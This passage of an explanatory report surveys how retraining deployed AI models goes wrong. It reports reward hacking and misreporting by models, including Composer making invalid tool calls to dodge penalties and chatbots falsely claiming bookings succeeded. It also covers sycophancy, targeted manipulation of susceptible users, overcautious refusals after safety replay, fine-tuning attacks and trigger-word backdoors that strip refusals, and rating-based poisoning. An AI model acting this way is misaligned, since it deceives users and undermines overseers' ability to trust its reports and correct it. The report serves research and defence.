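Such records make some corrections possible. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that the model's predictions influenced. This would help if plenty of similar patients had gone untreated. But if doctors treat nearly everyone the model flags, the untreated high-risk patients are few and unusual, perhaps because a doctor saw a reason to ignore the warning. The developer then has too little data on what happens to high-risk patients without treatment, much as a lender that refuses everyone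 below a cut-off has no data on whether they would have repaid.

### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

In other cases doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor outlook because the treatment is scarce, harsh or apparently futile, so a prediction of death can help cause it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. If stem-cell transplant patients fall below that level, they stop getting ECMO and fewer of them survive. The machines may later improve enough to help these patients, but the hospital wouldn't find out because it no longer uses ECMO on them.

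van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that the usual measure of accuracy can rise while this happens. Their example concerns radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, a hospital decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest, which means those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who gain the most.

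Suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour, and six-month survival when everyone gets radiotherapy is 70% for slow-growing tumours and 50% for fast-growing ones. If the new policy withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, their survival falls to 30%, so 20 more patients die within six months. The standard accuracy measure, the AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the survival gap between the two groups has widened.

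Whether a rise in AUC is good news depends on what doctors did before and whom they now treat. For a simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues work out all the combinations:

| Whom doctors now treat | Earlier policy | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
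| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The setting has two groups of patients in a fixed mix, and an earlier policy that treated either all patients or none. Real hospitals are more complicated, so the table is more useful as a warning than as a diagnostic tool. In numerical experiments, AUC rose for some harmful models even without extreme treatment effects, in some cases by more than 0.1.

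Calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, is more informative. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 50% survival for fast-growing tumours and the hospital observed 30%, so a calibration check would reveal that something had changed. But a model that saves lives also becomes miscalibrated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting, a clinical model can be calibrated both before and after release only if it made no difference to outcomes, either because it changed no treatment decisions or because it changed them only where the treatment has no effect.

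Retraining is the natural response to miscalibration, but here it removes the evidence of harm. The new version predicts 30% survival for fast-growing tumours, which matches the records, and the hospital continues to withhold radiotherapy. The model is now performatively stable and has a better AUC than the original, but there are 20 more deaths.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues would instead test the decision to use the model. In a cluster randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which caregivers get access to the predictions, then compare how the two groups' patients fare. This directly measures the benefit or harm of using the model, whether its predictions tend to fulfil or defeat themselves. The result applies only to the model version and treatment policy in the trial, so each update would need a new trial, which a hospital that retrains every month could not run.

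### Models trained on their own output

A generative model can alter its future training data without anyone acting on a prediction, because its output is data. People publish text and images from current models on the web, and developers collect web pages to train the next models.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting decline model collapse. In early collapse, the model loses the rare cases in the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

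Limited sampling is the main cause. Suppose that one document in 1,000 concerns a rare disease, and each generation of the model trains on 1,000 documents sampled from the previous generation. There is a 37% chance that the first sample contains no document about the disease. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its sample will then never produce one, and neither will later generations. The frequencies of other kinds of document also drift by chance, and any that reach zero stay there. If this continues for long enough with no new data, only one kind of document is left.

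Two other errors can build up alongside this one. The model may be too simple to represent the data, or the training procedure may favour the wrong solution even with unlimited examples.

In their main language experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next generation on that dataset, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between at each word. Perplexity rose from 20 to 28 when none of the original data was kept. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

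The output became more typical overall, but later models also produced text that the first model would almost never have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote a list of jackrabbits with different coloured tails.

The early stage may be worse for safety testing, because average quality can still look good while the model is losing rare cases, where failures often matter most. If testers draw their examples from the same contaminated pool, the test will also have too few rare cases.

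### Whether keeping the original data prevents collapse

Shumailov and colleagues' theory assumes that each model generation's output replaces the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues object in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that data on the web accumulate. They compared replacement and accumulation mathematically for linear regression, where each generation fits a line to labels produced by the previous one, with fresh random noise added to the labels.

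If new data replace old, the test error grows in proportion to the number of generations n. If they accumulate, generation i contributes only a fraction 1/i of the training data when it arrives. Its noise therefore adds 1/i² to the squared error, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Some of the benefit comes from having more data, so the paper also considers a dataset that grows at the same rate but contains only the latest model's output. Relative to the first generation, the errors are:

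| Generations | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Experiments with neural networks mostly agreed. Language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, got worse when synthetic stories replaced the old ones, but stayed as good or improved when synthetic stories were added to the old ones. (The stories treated as real data had themselves come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.) When data accumulated, a model of molecule shapes also held steady over eight generations, but a model of human faces still got worse. Its error rose, though considerably more slowly than when data was replaced, and the faces it generated lost details such as glasses.

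Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. *Position* (2025) finds conflicting definitions in use, sometimes within one paper. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues count it as collapse only if the error grows without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as a model being much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A model whose error levels off has not collapsed by the first definition, but it may have by the second. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), accumulating synthetic data leaves the final model worse than training on the real data alone. The second definition is more useful for assurance, because an error rate may level off above the acceptable limit.

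By late 2026, researchers broadly agreed that collapse is inevitable if models train only on synthetic data, and that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reaches both conclusions. Cases between these extremes are less settled. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions, and that the outcome also depends on the quality of the first model and how the dataset grows.

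The share of real data needed seems to vary between systems. In Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, keeping 10% of the original text nearly prevented the decline. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that errors in diffusion models, a common type of image generator, continued to accumulate when 10% of each round's data was fresh.

Developers can also add information from outside the loop by checking the synthetic data. The method in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) generates many new questions, selects those that target the current model's weaknesses and gets verified answers to them. It then trains the next version on all the verified data so far, starting each time from the same base model rather than from the previous version.

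This suits a company that produces its own synthetic data, but it is much harder to apply to web text, because the developer may not know which passages a model wrote. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that existing remedies depend on the developer controlling the loop, knowing which model generated the data or having reliable labels.

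## Training on the reactions of users

Users of a deployed model accept or delete its suggestions, press a thumbs-up button, complain or leave, and developers can turn these reactions into rewards for further training. This data acquisition is active, because users can react only to what the model has shown them. Training on these rewards also reinforces output that pleases users for the wrong reasons, along with output that helps them.

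### Cursor's production loop

Cursor's code editor includes a model called Composer, which writes and edits software on a programmer's instructions. Most of its training takes place in simulated coding sessions, but a programmer is much harder to simulate than a computer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company therefore also trains Composer on its real users. In March 2026, each cycle had five steps:

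1. Serve the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, to users.
2. Record how users respond, and turn billions of tokens (word fragments) of interaction into rewards.
3. Adjust all the weights so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.
4. Run the new checkpoint through a set of tests to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, release it and start again.

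A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day. Because the cycle is so short, almost all the data is on-policy (produced by the version being trained).

The tests in step 4 include CursorBench. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), CursorBench tasks come from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers, and the median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests. The tasks don't depend on customers' reactions, so they provide a partly independent check on the reward, but the engineers' work may differ from that of customers.

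Cursor also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. For Composer 1.5, the loop produced these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

The gains in user reactions are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The first measure would also improve if the model avoided difficult edits, as Composer did at one point.

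Cursor had already used the approach on Tab, a simpler model that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with an example. Suppose Tab should show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

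0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 25%. The actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and other factors.

Tab has a selective-labels problem, because Cursor never learns whether a user would have accepted a suggestion that Tab didn't show. The training method lets the model choose partly at random which suggestions to show, so it still shows some doubtful ones and learns from users' reactions.

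Tab's loop took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Composer's tasks are longer and more varied than Tab's, which makes a good reward harder to design. Cursor twice found that training had led to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure.

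The first case involved tool calls, the commands with which Composer reads files and runs programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Suppose that the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and Composer has a 20% chance of succeeding at some task. A real attempt gets an average reward of −0.6, while an invalid call gets 0 because the example is discarded. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so its behaviour determined which of its failures entered the data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. In its account, Cursor does not explain how it noticed the problem.

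In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of the reward depended on its edits and it could not lose reward for code it never wrote. Asking is often right when an instruction is ambiguous, but a flaw in the reward function meant the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward function.

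Jackson and colleagues accept that training on real users increases the risk of reward hacking, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack in effect gives developers a bug report.

The two cases give this argument only limited support. A reward built from users' behaviour had encouraged the excessive questions, and Cursor caught them by monitoring. Monitoring can also work in simulations. While training Composer 2 in simulated sessions, Cursor noticed that the model had started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the command line. The company sometimes adds rewards to correct such habits, and in a simulation it can do so before any customer is affected.

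The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want. If it did, a higher reward would mean a better model by definition, but reward hacking happens because this assumption is false.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter users whether or not they deserved it. The updated model also endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

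OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

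The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that this version won its A/B tests because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' approval. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. If flattery raises ratings, it improves both the training reward and the test result.

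OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, feedback and other signals had made the problem clear. That night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time and blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback.

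The company then changed its release process:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can now block a release even if the A/B results look good.
- The release tests include sycophancy.
- Spot checks by expert testers count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- Announcements of updates describe known limitations, even when the changes seem small.

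OpenAI also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT 5 vs GPT 4o* reports that OpenAI cut sycophantic responses from 14.5% to under 6% with GPT-5, released later in 2025.

### Which faults users expose

Cursor's argument works best for faults that users notice quickly and dislike. If Composer's code doesn't run, the programmer deletes it or complains, and the reward falls. The GPT-4o case partly supports the argument, since user feedback helped OpenAI recognise the problem within days of release. But the ratings used in training had encouraged the fault, and the A/B test had favoured the faulty model.

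One reason is that people often like sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. People who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues' 2026 version of the study in *Science*, which covers three experiments with 2,405 participants in total, also found that a single sycophantic conversation made people less willing to make amends.

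The other person in the conflict bears some of the harm but never rates the conversation. Software can also harm outsiders. Composer's users usually react to an edit within an hour. If an attacker finds a security flaw in the code six months later, the programmer's customers may suffer, but the reward for that code stays the same.

Meta trained directly on approval in an experiment with its own chatbot. Users can put a heart on a reply, called a Love reaction, though they do so for only about one reply in 1,000. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict these reactions and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts each:

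| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | n/a | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tend to give Love reactions at the end of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version trained with the highest weight on Love reactions began ending conversations unnecessarily, sometimes saying goodbye in reply after reply. A developer who looked only at Love reactions would have chosen this version, but Han and colleagues found the fault by reading conversations.

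Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, scores from the model that predicted Love reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in those reactions in A/B tests. The model also correctly predicted that the two new versions would get more Love reactions. But more Love reactions did not mean more useful answers, and Han and colleagues recommend using the score to screen releases only alongside separate checks, including ones for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

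Anthropic's records show that users' ratings don't always reflect harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier to search more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude for those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments or lead to actions that conflict with the user's values. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

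The results differed where the transcript showed signs that the harm had actually happened. If users had adopted false beliefs, ratings were still above average, presumably because the users didn't know the beliefs were false. If they had acted against their own values or adopted judgments that weren't their own, ratings were well below average. Users in those transcripts often expressed regret, for example because they had sent a message the model wrote and later felt that it wasn't really theirs.

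Users do penalise some harms once they recognise them. But a transcript shows regret only if the user returns to the conversation and expresses it, and someone who regrets a message weeks later may never do so. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Severe cases are also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in fewer than one in 1,000.

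### Rewards for changing the users

Training on reactions can also reward a system for changing the people who react. A recommender, for example, can score better by making its users easier to predict. In 2020, Krueger and colleagues tested when a learner acts on this incentive. They call the incentive hidden if it exists but the learner doesn't act on it. This can happen when a recommender is trained only to predict the next click, because it gets no credit for its effect on later clicks.

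To test whether such incentives stay hidden, Krueger and colleagues built a simple game in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains the learner an extra half point now but loses it a full point in the next round. A learner that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages zero. The learners in the test were supposed to maximize reward only in the current round, so they should always have defected. Cooperating counted as a failure because it meant giving up reward now to change the learner's future situation, much as a recommender might show a worse article now to make its users more predictable later.

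Under ordinary training, the learners almost always passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed the test by cooperating. The reward was the same, but learners that happened to have cooperated were doing better when the replacements were made, so they were more likely to be copied.

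Even a method without this outer selection step failed in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its last move, so its data mostly consisted of cooperation after cooperation, which earns zero, and defection after defection, which earns −0.5. A learner that ignores future rewards would therefore overestimate the value of cooperation.

In a news service simulated by Krueger and colleagues, population-based training improved prediction accuracy sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Because they designed the simulation so that recommendations could change users, it shows how selection can amplify such changes but not how large they are on a real service. They proposed repeatedly moving learners between copies of the environment, so that any change one learner caused would benefit another. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

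Companies may create a similar outer loop when they use A/B tests to decide what to release. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*, an essay prompted by the GPT-4o update, argues that releasing only the updates that keep users coming back optimises for retention. Suppose half of a company's updates happen to make its chatbot more flattering, and flattery brings users back. If the company releases only the updates that increase the share of users who return, most of the released updates will make the chatbot more flattering, even though nobody trained it to flatter.

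### Learning which users to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when some users reward harmful behaviour. The researchers had a language model play the users and give a small chatbot thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They then trained the chatbot on those ratings and repeated the process with the new version.

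In one setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy setting, users wanted approval for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage it. The chatbot had refused before this training, and it changed after only a few rounds.

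Not everyone would reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues also made 98% of the therapy users give sensible feedback. The chatbot learned to recognise the other 2% from background details, such as signs that they were gullible or overly dependent on it. It encouraged these users' harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

This behaviour is hard to detect with a general test. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot's scores were no different from the original model's. A benchmark whose questions contain no signs of a susceptible user won't trigger the behaviour, however many questions it has. Detecting it requires conversations like those used in training, which outside testers usually don't have.

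The attempts to prevent manipulation had mixed results:

- Mixing in standard safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was.
- Another language model removed harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to recognise as manipulation.

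The chatbot's written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. It almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user.

The largest model in these experiments had 27 billion parameters, and all the users were simulated, so the results show what such training can do but not how often it has these effects in real products. Later work with real users supports parts of the explanation. In Meta's experiment, Love reactions rose most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where users may be especially open to influence. Users' ratings of Claude conversations show that they sometimes reward answers that could mislead them. Neither study tested whether a deployed model had learned to single out susceptible people.

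Sharma and colleagues found a more reassuring result for preference models, which predict what people will prefer and whose scores developers often use for training instead of raw ratings. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers from a chatbot, generated up to 32 answers to each, and kept the one that a standard preference model scored highest. This barely raised or lowered the share of harmful answers. The preference model had learned to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which probably offset some of the incentive in raw ratings, but it did not reliably steer the chatbot away from harmful answers.

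Ratings may also become less representative over time. Among the rated Claude conversations, the share that raised these concerns increased between late 2024 and late 2025, and Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. One possibility is that as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people leave ratings complaining about them, so other conversations make up a larger share of the feedback.

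### Users who corrupt the feedback

Some users give misleading feedback on purpose. In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Tay repeated some of these on request, so not all of them resulted from learning.

Rating buttons give users less control than Tay did, because users can rate only what the model writes. Some users still reward bad answers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a real chat in which a user praised a model for an answer that broke its safety rules. Developers might expect thousands of honest ratings to outweigh a few like this.

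*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is not always enough. In its experiments, one user with no special access could change a model's behaviour for everyone through ordinary prompts and ratings. The altered models stated invented facts, repeated false financial news or wrote insecure code. Their general ability scores barely changed, so a test of general ability alone would have missed the problem. The experiments used small models and small datasets, and the malicious ratings made up a larger share of the data than one person's ratings would on a popular service.

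An update gate can stop some of these attacks if its test data are trustworthy. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) studies a system that learns from feedback by writing rules for itself instead of changing its weights. In the experiments, corrupted feedback repeatedly led the system to write harmful rules. None of these rules replaced the existing ones when the data used to check new rules were clean, but harmful rules passed and stayed in use when some of those data were also corrupted. A developer who draws both the training data and the release tests from user feedback therefore gives an attacker a way to influence both.

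## How updates erode properties a model was tested for

An update can make a model less safe even if nobody has manipulated the data and the reward is sound. Training a neural network on something new also changes how it behaves in other situations, and the network can lose abilities or habits that earlier versions reliably showed in tests. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting.

### Why new training overwrites old behaviour

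Each training step moves the weights in the direction that most quickly reduces the loss on the current data. Let g_new be the gradient of that loss, which points in the direction of steepest increase, and let η be the step size. One step changes the weights by −η × g_new, so the loss on an older task changes by about

−η × (g_new · g_old),

where g_old is the older task's gradient. If the two tasks pull the weights in opposing directions, the product in brackets is negative and the old loss rises. The step depends only on the new data, so nothing counteracts the rise.

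A model with two weights, a and h, shows how refusals can disappear this way. It gives every request a score of a, adds h if the request is harmful, and complies if the total is above zero. Safety training has set a to 1 and h to −2, so the model complies with ordinary requests, which score 1, and refuses harmful ones, which score −1. A developer then trains the model on ordinary requests until they score 4. This raises a to 4 but leaves h at −2, because h isn't added to the score of an ordinary request. A harmful request now scores 4 − 2 = 2, so the model complies.

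The training data contained nothing harmful, and the weight that responds to harm is unchanged. Testing during training might have given little warning, since the model refuses every harmful request until a passes 2 and none after that.

Real networks have billions of weights, and larger networks have more room to keep tasks separate. Partly for this reason, Chan considers forgetting less of a problem than it used to be (*What happens after we solve continual learning?*), but refusals have still proved fragile.

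### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller dataset. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chatbots on popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share that got a 5:

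| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images) | 0% | 18.8% |

One pass through the data was enough to cause the damage. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst-affected categories, so a test that covered only other categories would have understated the damage. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally made it worse.

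Deliberate attacks did far more damage. Ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%.

These are old models, but later work found the same weakness. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) safety-trained an open model, then fine-tuned it on one of three harmless tasks. The model fulfilled 66.0% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on school maths, 46.4% after programming and 6.2% after judging whether film reviews were positive. A developer could hardly have predicted that order from the content of the data. However, the safety training used only 10,000 examples, so commercial models may be less affected.

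### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also produce harmful behaviour that does not appear in the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity.

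*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Models trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, while models trained on correct answers to the same questions did not. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder to filter out of training data, had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

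The same paper tested conditions closer to learning from deployment, with more mixed results:

- Reinforcement learning with a reward for wrong advice also caused broad misalignment.
- Reward hacking on real coding tasks did not, but it did make the model more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.
- Natural data written by people caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

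Ordinary user data may therefore be less dangerous than the synthetic datasets in most of these experiments.

One explanation is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character in its original training, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones. To test this, Wang and colleagues broke the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning. Artificially strengthening one "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to web pages with recurring stories about villains and domination.

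However, researchers still dispute the cause. Domingues and colleagues describe rival explanations based on the intent that the data imply and on the training process. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) tests whether the effect is robust by training models alternately on harmful and sound financial advice.

The damage can be easy to repair. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that Wang and colleagues measured. But some repaired models pass standard tests and still misbehave when something in the context triggers it. Qi and colleagues had built a trigger like this on purpose. Their model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of plain harmful instructions, but to 63.3% when three chosen words followed the instruction.

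A single misalignment score can also hide which behaviours have become worse. Many studies measure misalignment with fewer than about 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets, on 3,202 questions covering eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall score often differed substantially in which behaviours had become worse. A release test that tracks only the overall score could miss a change in specific behaviours from one version to the next.

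Checking training examples one by one does not always work either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned a GPT-4.1 model on insecure code and then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666, but another model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. This matters for developers who train new versions of a model on text that earlier versions wrote.

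### Replaying old examples

The oldest remedy for forgetting is to mix examples of the old behaviour into the new training data. Qi and colleagues added between 250 and 1,000 safety examples to the Alpaca fine-tuning data. This reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of the most harmful answers from 31.8% to around 20%, which was still nearly four times the rate before fine-tuning.

More elaborate methods did much better in the experiments of Alssum and colleagues. Three of them show the main approaches:

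- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how important each weight is to the old behaviour and penalises changes to the important ones. The penalty for a weight is (λ/2) × F × (change)², where F is its estimated importance and λ sets the overall strength.
- Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) stores some safety examples. If a training step would make the model worse on them, it removes the part of the step that does so.
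- Dark experience replay (DER) stores safety examples together with the original model's exact output scores, and penalises the new model for departing from those scores.

In the two-weight model, EWC would protect refusals by keeping the weight *a* near 1, but the model could then barely learn the new task. A-GEM would let *a* rise while lowering the weight *h* by the same amount. When *a* reached 4, *h* would be −5, and harmful requests would still score −1.

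The table shows the results for the open model after training on harmless data. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils.

| Method | Attack success after maths | Maths problems solved | Attack success after programming | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
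| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

DER also preserved safety best when some of the user's data was harmful. With 30% harmful examples in the maths data, the attack success rate was 4.8% with DER, compared with 84.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. In a test with 10% harmful data, storing only 50 examples gave most of the benefit.

The main drawback was that the DER model was too cautious. After maths training with 10% harmful data, it refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% for the ordinary model.

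Replay also requires developers to know which behaviours they want to keep and to have examples of them. Examples of refusals are easy to store, but examples of a property such as not manipulating vulnerable users are harder to collect. Replay gives no direct protection to behaviours that nobody thought to store.

### Leaving out the examples that change the model most

Developers without suitable safety data can instead choose which new examples to train on. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured the length of each example's gradient, which indicates how strongly the example changes the weights. Training on the examples with the longest gradients damaged refusals the most. These examples were mostly questions with very short answers, unlike the long answers a chatbot usually writes, so an example can harm safety even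 when its content is unrelated to safety.

Bach and colleagues think such examples undo safety training by pulling the model back towards its earlier behaviour. Safety training uses far less data than the training that precedes it, and some research suggests that later fine-tuning tends to make a model revert. Consistent with this explanation, Bach and colleagues found that after training on the long-gradient examples, the models' outputs were closer to those of the model before safety training.

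Their method discards examples with an unusually high or low loss, then keeps the 20% of each batch whose gradients are closest to the median length. They tested it by training three models on four tasks in sequence and averaging attack success over the stages:

| Model | All examples | Random 20% | Selected 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
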